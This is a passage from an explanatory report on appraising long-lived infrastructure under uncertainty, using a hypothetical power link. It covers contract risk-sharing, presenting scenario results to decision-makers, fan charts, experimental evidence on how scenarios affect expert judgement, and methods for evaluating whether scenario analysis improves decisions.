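Its weak point is that the obligation lasts only 12 years. If consumers repaid a line in equal instalments over 40 years at 3.5% interest, about 83% of its cost would still be outstanding when the obligation ended. For the power link, a 12-year contract would have expired three years before the smelter closed. The remaining risk is smaller if other customers can use the line, as they often can near a growing city. Where they can't, the regulator should ask for a longer contract or a larger upfront payment.

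FERC addressed the subject nationally in June 2026 with orders to all six regional grid operators it regulates. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested that a large customer could be defined as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. That is twice AEP Ohio's threshold, and any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

Developers of new power stations can make similar commitments. In a 2026 case about the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, FERC described a trade in which generators pay fixed fees up front and have fewer chances to withdraw. In return, they know what connecting to the grid will cost.

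### When an unforeseen future arrives

Even if the parties divide the risks in their scenarios carefully, something outside those scenarios may happen. Suppose the government decides that both regions must have the same electricity price. The large link would still save £50m a year in generating costs, but a merchant investor whose income comes from the price difference would earn nothing, and could save the £5m yearly running cost by switching the link off. The backers had listed new pricing rules in their uncertainty log, but none of their four scenarios separates the link's value to the regions from the investor's income.

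In such a case both sides would gain from a new contract, since the link is worth far more running than idle. But the investor may threaten to switch the link off, and the government may offer very little because it knows that the investor can't move the cable. Investors who fear this will ask for a higher return at the start or won't invest.

A contract can't list every event, but it can state in advance what kinds of event will reopen it and who will decide the new terms. Order 1920 requires planners to reconsider a selected line in three situations:

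- delays threaten the reliability of the grid;
- costs rise well above the estimate;
- a significant change in the law raises doubts about whether the line is still worthwhile.

A change in the law is a reason to reconsider a line only if planners expected the line to open in the second half of the 20-year period. When costs or laws change, planners must update both the benefits and the costs, and FERC expects them to use the latest scenarios. They must also set a point after which they will not reconsider a line, such as when the developer has all its permits. Developers need that certainty to invest, but consumers then carry the risk of later surprises.

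Regular reviews are another solution. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2021) reports that Ofwat wanted its five-yearly price reviews to become "staging posts" in a 25-year strategy and planned to revisit its common scenarios at each one. A water company can therefore adjust its plans without claiming that a disaster has happened. Reviews are more useful to companies that invest continuously than to the developer of a single link, who spends nearly all the money before the first review.

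Any chance to reopen a contract also tempts people to misuse it. A firm may bid too low for a concession, expecting to renegotiate once the government depends on the firm. When several water companies appealed for higher returns after the 2024 price review, Ofwat objected that some were asking customers to take on risks created by their own heavy borrowing. It warned that rescuing companies from the consequences of past financing decisions would weaken their reason to borrow prudently.

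The original scenarios help separate a surprise from a risk that somebody has already accepted. If the smelter closes after year 12 instead of year 15, the investor loses more than the table showed, but it knew about the risk and has no good claim to new terms. A single electricity price imposed by the government is different, because nobody agreed to carry that risk and the investor couldn't influence it.

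A flexible concession makes the settlement easier, because the contract already sets how much the firm is owed. After ten years of steady growth, the large link's owner would have collected £374m of its £800m in present value. The government could buy the link for the remaining £426m, equivalent to about £601m in year ten, less an allowance for costs included in the bid that the firm would no longer have to pay. It could then run the link under whatever pricing rules it chose.

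## Reporting the results and checking whether they improve decisions

The link's backers have compared designs, weights and contracts, but the board members who approve the money may have only a few pages to read and an hour to discuss them. If those pages give only an NPV of £161m, the board won't learn about the smelter, even if the analysts ran many scenarios.

### What a decision-maker should see

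The Department for Transport says that decision makers on British transport schemes should receive at least the uncertainty log, a statement on the quality of the analysis, the results of the scenarios and sensitivity tests, the switching values, and a value-for-money category with an explanation. For any scenario that could change the decision, they should also get a table of all the scheme's main effects.

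A benefit-cost ratio between 0 and 1 counts as poor value for money, 1 to 1.5 as low, 1.5 to 2 as medium and 2 to 4 as high. If the large power link were a transport scheme, its results would look like this:

| Scenario | NPV | Benefit-cost ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | £161m | 1.18 | Low |
| Industrial boom | £600m | 1.66 | Medium |
| Early closure | −£282m | 0.67 | Poor |
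| Local generation | −£100m | 0.89 | Poor |

The ratios of 0.67 and 1.66 come from two particular scenarios, and the board needs to know which ones. If an analyst reports only "a ratio between 0.67 and 1.66", board members might mistake the range for a margin of error and assume that the true ratio is probably near the middle.

The ratio also doesn't show the size of a project. The 1.6 TWh cable from the computer search costs 20% less than the large link and delivers 20% less under steady growth, so both have a ratio of 1.18, but the cable's NPV is £129m and the large link's is £161m.

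Neither figure shows who gains, because the NPV gives only the net effect and a link usually lowers electricity prices in the region that receives power and raises them in the region that sends it. Rohr and Batley recommend reporting outcomes such as efficiency, safety and carbon emissions separately, because decision makers may disagree about how much each is worth. If the NPV already includes a value for carbon, the report should label the separate figure as part of the total, because readers may otherwise count it twice.

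Reports should show scenario and sensitivity results on the same page. In an illustrative table in the department's toolkit, a scheme has a core benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.1 across the seven national scenarios, but from 0.8 to 2.2 when the analyst varies the costs. A minister who saw only the scenarios would think the scheme always covered its costs.

The large link's switching values are a £161m fall in the present value of its benefits, which would move it from the low category to poor, and a £292m rise, which would move it to medium. The department also asks for the likelihood of each category, in words such as "possible" or "very likely".

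This request is hard to reconcile with the department's advice to give every scenario equal prominence in charts and avoid suggesting that one is more likely than another. An analyst can't call the low category "very likely" without some view of which scenarios are likely. The analyst can still follow the advice by showing the results by scenario first, then giving the likelihoods as a separate judgement and naming the people who made it.

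The board also needs to know what would change the advice. If the analysts recommend the expandable link, their summary could be as short as this:

| What to show | Expandable link |
|---|---|
| Result in each scenario | £130m under steady growth, £480m in a boom, −£110m after early closure, zero with more local generation |
| Condition of failure | The smelter closes early |
| Switching value | Best on average if the chance of early closure is between 21% and 65%, with the other scenarios weighted 5:3:1 |
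| What would change the advice | Signed contracts for new factories would favour the large link, and firm signs of closure would favour the small link or none |
| What nobody has tested | A single electricity price for both regions |

The last row lets board members add something the analysts missed, but it is easy to leave out because it makes the work look unfinished.

### Fan charts and alternative scenarios

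A fan chart shows a forecast as a set of shaded bands that widen into the future. In the Bank of England's inflation charts, the darkest band should contain the outcome 30 times out of 100, and all the bands together should contain it 90 times. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended abolishing these charts. He argued that their conceptual foundations were weak, that the public paid them little attention and that the Bank could convey most of the same information more directly.

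He wanted to replace them with a section on uncertainty that included the Bank's record of past errors, an analysis of the recent ones and an overview of the main risks. Unlike a shaded band, the alternative scenarios he recommended can show how a particular shock, such as a jump in energy prices, would affect the economy and how the Bank might respond.

Bernanke warned that too many scenarios could confuse the public. For the committee's own discussions, he suggested starting with at least one scenario for a different interest-rate policy, one or two for specific risks and sometimes one for a disputed assumption. He didn't want the Bank to publish the same scenarios every time. That flexibility suits a committee that meets eight times a year, but giving it to the promoter of a single project would be riskier, because the promoter could drop whichever scenario looked bad.

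The Bank has since adopted a scenario-based approach. In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former members of the Bank's rate-setting committee defend the change as suited to uncertain times. The Bank still published a fan chart in May 2025, which the Department for Transport reproduces in its 2026 toolkit as an option for transport analysts.

A fan chart is a poor choice for showing the power link's yearly income. It would show a band that widens smoothly over 40 years, but if the smelter closes, income will fall to zero in a single year. A separate line for each of the four scenarios would show that drop. A fan chart works better for an uncertainty with a good statistical record, such as the effect of the weather on the link's income next year.

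Bars with an error range at the tip can also mislead, because some readers assume that the true value probably lies inside the bar, although it could just as easily lie beyond it. The department suggests violin plots, which are widest at the most likely values, but warns that readers who haven't seen one before may not understand it. A small table is often safer for a board.

### How experts responded to scenarios

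Clear reports are useful only if they affect what people decide. The best evidence on infrastructure comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). They ran three workshops for American transport agencies planning roads, railways, ports and other freight infrastructure for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice.

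A few days before each workshop, the experts answered a questionnaire about the possible investments. Each then received one of three or four scenarios and spent the morning discussing it with others who had the same one. They divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon the groups presented their conclusions to one another and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The experts answered the questionnaire again after each session.

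| Workshop | Pairs of answers compared | Change between the first and last questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department, 16 investments | 343 | 55% of answers changed, with no clear change in overall confidence |
| Ocean port, 15 investments | 285 | 69% of answers changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal agency, 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | The share choosing the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

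In the first two workshops, an answer counted as changed if the expert switched between yes and no or became more or less confident. Experts often changed their answers, but in opposite directions, so the average hardly changed.

The morning session influenced how the experts changed their answers. At the port, 62 of the changed answers were about investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario, and 63% of these became more favourable. Another 70 were about investments the group had found wasteful, and 69% of these became less favourable. A board that sees only one scenario will therefore probably come to favour investments that suit that scenario. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their answers, compared with 71% overall.

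The third workshop is the most relevant to the power link because the experts considered how to invest as well as whether to. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure and choose the projects later. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. Half the answers still favoured specific projects, perhaps because the experts thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it would need work in any future.

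A serious weakness of these results, which Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge, is that there was no control group, because the agencies wanted every participant's advice. Some people change their answers whenever they repeat a questionnaire, and a day of discussion with other experts might have changed minds without any scenarios. The third questionnaire also drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, which may have suggested the answer the organisers hoped for. Its 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so the result may be less certain than the statistical test suggests.

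The workshops provide decent evidence that experts' judgements follow the scenarios they discuss, and weaker evidence that scenarios make them prefer flexible plans. The workshops don't show that the judgements improved.

### Confidence, probability and framing

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, as many planners hope they will. Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure. By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group when making forecasts that spanned five decades, on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate.

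Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict with Schoemaker's results: he had no control group, and his students chose issues they already knew about. If the second explanation is right, the benefit he found may not extend to infrastructure decisions, which depend on unfamiliar quantities such as electricity demand in year 30.

Showing opposite scenarios together may even make matters worse. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made forecasts from a good or bad scenario. When they also saw the opposite one, their forecasts became more extreme and their confidence rose. The second scenario should have made no difference, because it described another future. The link's backers could avoid this by having separate groups estimate volumes for the boom and for early closure before anyone compares the estimates, much as the American workshops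 did.

Scenarios can also distort probabilities, because each story seems plausible once somebody has told it in detail. Philip Tetlock (2005) found in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts who worked through detailed scenarios gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of the smelter's early closure at 20%. Asked to imagine the possible causes one by one, the same adviser might give 15% to low metal prices, 15% to the owner's bankruptcy and 10% to a new carbon tax. If only one of these can be the cause, they add up to a 40% chance of early closure, twice the adviser's first estimate.

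Planners who assign probabilities to their scenarios should ask for the probabilities of all the outcomes together and check that they add up to 100%. This only makes the numbers consistent and can't show which scenario the adviser has given too high a probability.

Phadnis and colleagues summarise a more encouraging experiment, in which Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For instance, a board might approve a link that "makes money in three futures out of four" but reject the same link if it "loses money in one out of four". Participants also rated their own decisions as better, but people are poor judges of their own decisions.

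Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants had to recommend how to manage a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. They explored a large set of options with a computer tool that presented the future as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

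This result is the most direct support for using scenarios to find robust options, but it comes from a laboratory task in which nobody had £800m at stake. A board that concentrates on the worst case could also be too cautious and reject every link, as happened under the worst-case criterion.

### The search for evidence on real decisions

Rohr and Batley looked for evidence from practice in their 2026 review for the Department for Transport. They searched Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers on scenario analysis combined with transport appraisal, transport modelling or cost-benefit analysis, and asked the AI assistant Copilot for the best papers. They also contacted 23 experts in several countries, 17 of whom replied, and the department supplied some documents.

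| Source | Documents found | Documents reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Academic databases | 60 | 6 |
| Copilot | 14 | 0 |
| Experts | 36 | 11 |
| Department for Transport | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 117 | 22 |

Both reviewers scored every document for relevance from 1 to 5 and kept the 22 that each of them scored 4 or higher. None of these showed how scenario analysis had affected a decision. Rohr and Batley call its effect on decisions an important question, and they first recommend research that follows the results from the model to the decision-makers.

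Even attempts to use scenarios often did not lead to a decision. Ives and colleagues developed 12 scenarios for Britain's infrastructure commission that could have been used to test policies, but their paper reports no such tests. Norwegian transport agencies planned to use their models to test ways of lowering emissions under a set of scenarios, but they ran short of time and money and settled for a qualitative discussion.

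The review's search terms concerned models and appraisal rather than decisions or judgement, so it doesn't show that scenarios have no effect. Its 22 documents don't include the American freight workshops, although these involved scenarios and transport investments, and their effect on experts was measured. A search of psychology and management journals would have found more, but it probably wouldn't have filled the main gap, the lack of studies that follow a real project from its scenarios to the final choice.

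Company data also don't show whether scenario planning improves decisions. A 2001 study by Phelps and colleagues linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use it.

### Comparing old scenarios with events

Another check is to compare old scenarios with what happened. The Department for Transport did this briefly for its 2022 behavioural change scenario, in which people worked, shopped and met online much more. The scenario assumed that 10% of trips would never return after the pandemic and that trends from 2011 to 2016 would then continue until 2041. By then, people would make 39% fewer commuting trips and 55% fewer visits to friends and relatives than in the core scenario. Travel has so far fallen by less than this.

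The scenario was deliberately low, and actual demand should exceed the lowest scenario most of the time, so this result doesn't make it a bad scenario. The comparison also covers only the first few years of projections that run to about 2060.

A full check would test whether events stayed within the range covered by the whole set of scenarios. Planners could easily pass that test by making the range very wide, but scenarios that allow traffic to halve or double will rarely help anyone choose a road. An evaluator should therefore record how wide the range was as well as whether events stayed within it, and compare it with a simple alternative, such as the core forecast plus or minus the average past error.

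The evaluator should also check whether the scenarios covered the combinations of outcomes that occurred. Suppose electricity demand and prices near the power link both stay within their ranges, but demand is high while prices are low. If no scenario combined high demand with low prices, the set has missed something important, even though it covered each value separately.

Bernanke proposes a way to find out why a forecast was wrong. The analyst reruns the old model with the true values of the outside conditions, such as fuel prices, that the forecasters had to assume. If $F$ is the original forecast, $M$ the result of the rerun and $A$ what happened, the error splits into two parts:

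$$F - A = (F - M) + (M - A)$$

Rerunning the forecast with the outside conditions that actually occurred splits the error into two parts. The gap between the original forecast and the rerun comes from wrong assumptions about those conditions, and the gap between the rerun and the actual result comes from the model or the forecasters' judgement. In an invented example, the link's backers forecast first-year benefits of £50m, the rerun gives £42m and the actual benefits are £38m. Wrong assumptions then account for £8m of the £12m error, and the model or the forecasters' judgement accounts for the other £4m. Better scenarios might have prepared the backers for the £8m shortfall, but reducing the £4m error would require a better model or better judgement.

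### Telling a good decision from a lucky one

Judging a decision by how it turned out can be very misleading. Suppose the link's four scenarios really are equally likely. The expandable link is then a better choice than the large one, because it is worth £30.25m more on average. But the large link does better in two of the four scenarios, steady growth and a boom, so anyone who judges by the outcome has a 50% chance of concluding that the better choice was a mistake.

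Looking at many projects helps less than one might expect. The gap between the two designs varies greatly between scenarios, with a standard deviation of £113.2m. Suppose an evaluator somehow knew how both designs would have performed on every project. To expect an average gap of twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck, the evaluator would need

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 113.2}{30.25}\right)^2 \approx 56$$

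projects. In reality each site gets only one design, so the evaluator has to compare different sites, and the results of each design vary even more than the gap between them. The same test would then require about 700 links of each design. No country has that many, and those it does have share the same economy, so their results aren't independent.

Comparing organisations that faced the same events can remove some of the effect of luck. Bernanke found that the Bank of England's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of six other central banks and of other British forecasters. He concluded that global shocks caused most of the errors and that any faults in the methods were common to central banks. A reviewer could compare two neighbouring grid operators in this way if they faced the same fuel prices and only one used scenarios.

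The Department for Transport defines a good decision as one whose makers state their goals, use the best available evidence, weigh the trade-offs and consider a wide range of views. Judging the process is fairer than judging by one outcome, but a team could appear to meet this standard by completing every table in the toolkit after its minister had already chosen the scheme.

### What a fair evaluation would measure

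A better test is whether the analysis changed the promoters' choices. Promoters could record their preferred design, size and opening date before they see the scenario results and again afterwards, as participants did in the American workshops' questionnaires. An evaluator could then count how often the design changed and ask independent experts which version is more robust, without telling them which came first. The experts should test both versions in new scenarios, because a design will look good in the scenarios its promoters used to improve it.

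The evaluation also needs a comparison group, which the workshops lacked. The department could choose at random which medium-sized schemes receive help with a full scenario analysis, while the others do only the required minimum. If that is unacceptable, it could compare schemes costing just under £50m with those costing just over, since the toolkit generally calls for more analysis above that figure. However, promoters have some freedom to choose their category, so the two groups might differ in other ways.

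Simulated projects can provide answers sooner than real ones. The competition to plan an imaginary Dutch water grid reveals 75 years of events in stages, so its organisers don't have to wait decades to see how the plans perform. Running the same plans through many simulated histories would also show which teams were just lucky, but it can't show whether a real minister would read the results.

Evaluators should follow rejected projects too. Evaluators who study only the links that were built will overrate a method that avoids stranded cables by rejecting too many links. If the backers decide against their link, an evaluator can still record electricity prices in both regions and estimate what the link would have earned.

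Finally, the evaluation should count the cost of the analysis, including any delay. If each study costs £1m and a switch from the large link to the expandable one is worth about £30m on average, the studies pay for themselves when one in 30 causes such a switch. Nobody yet knows whether real scenario studies achieve that rate, but a department that appraises dozens of schemes a year could find out.
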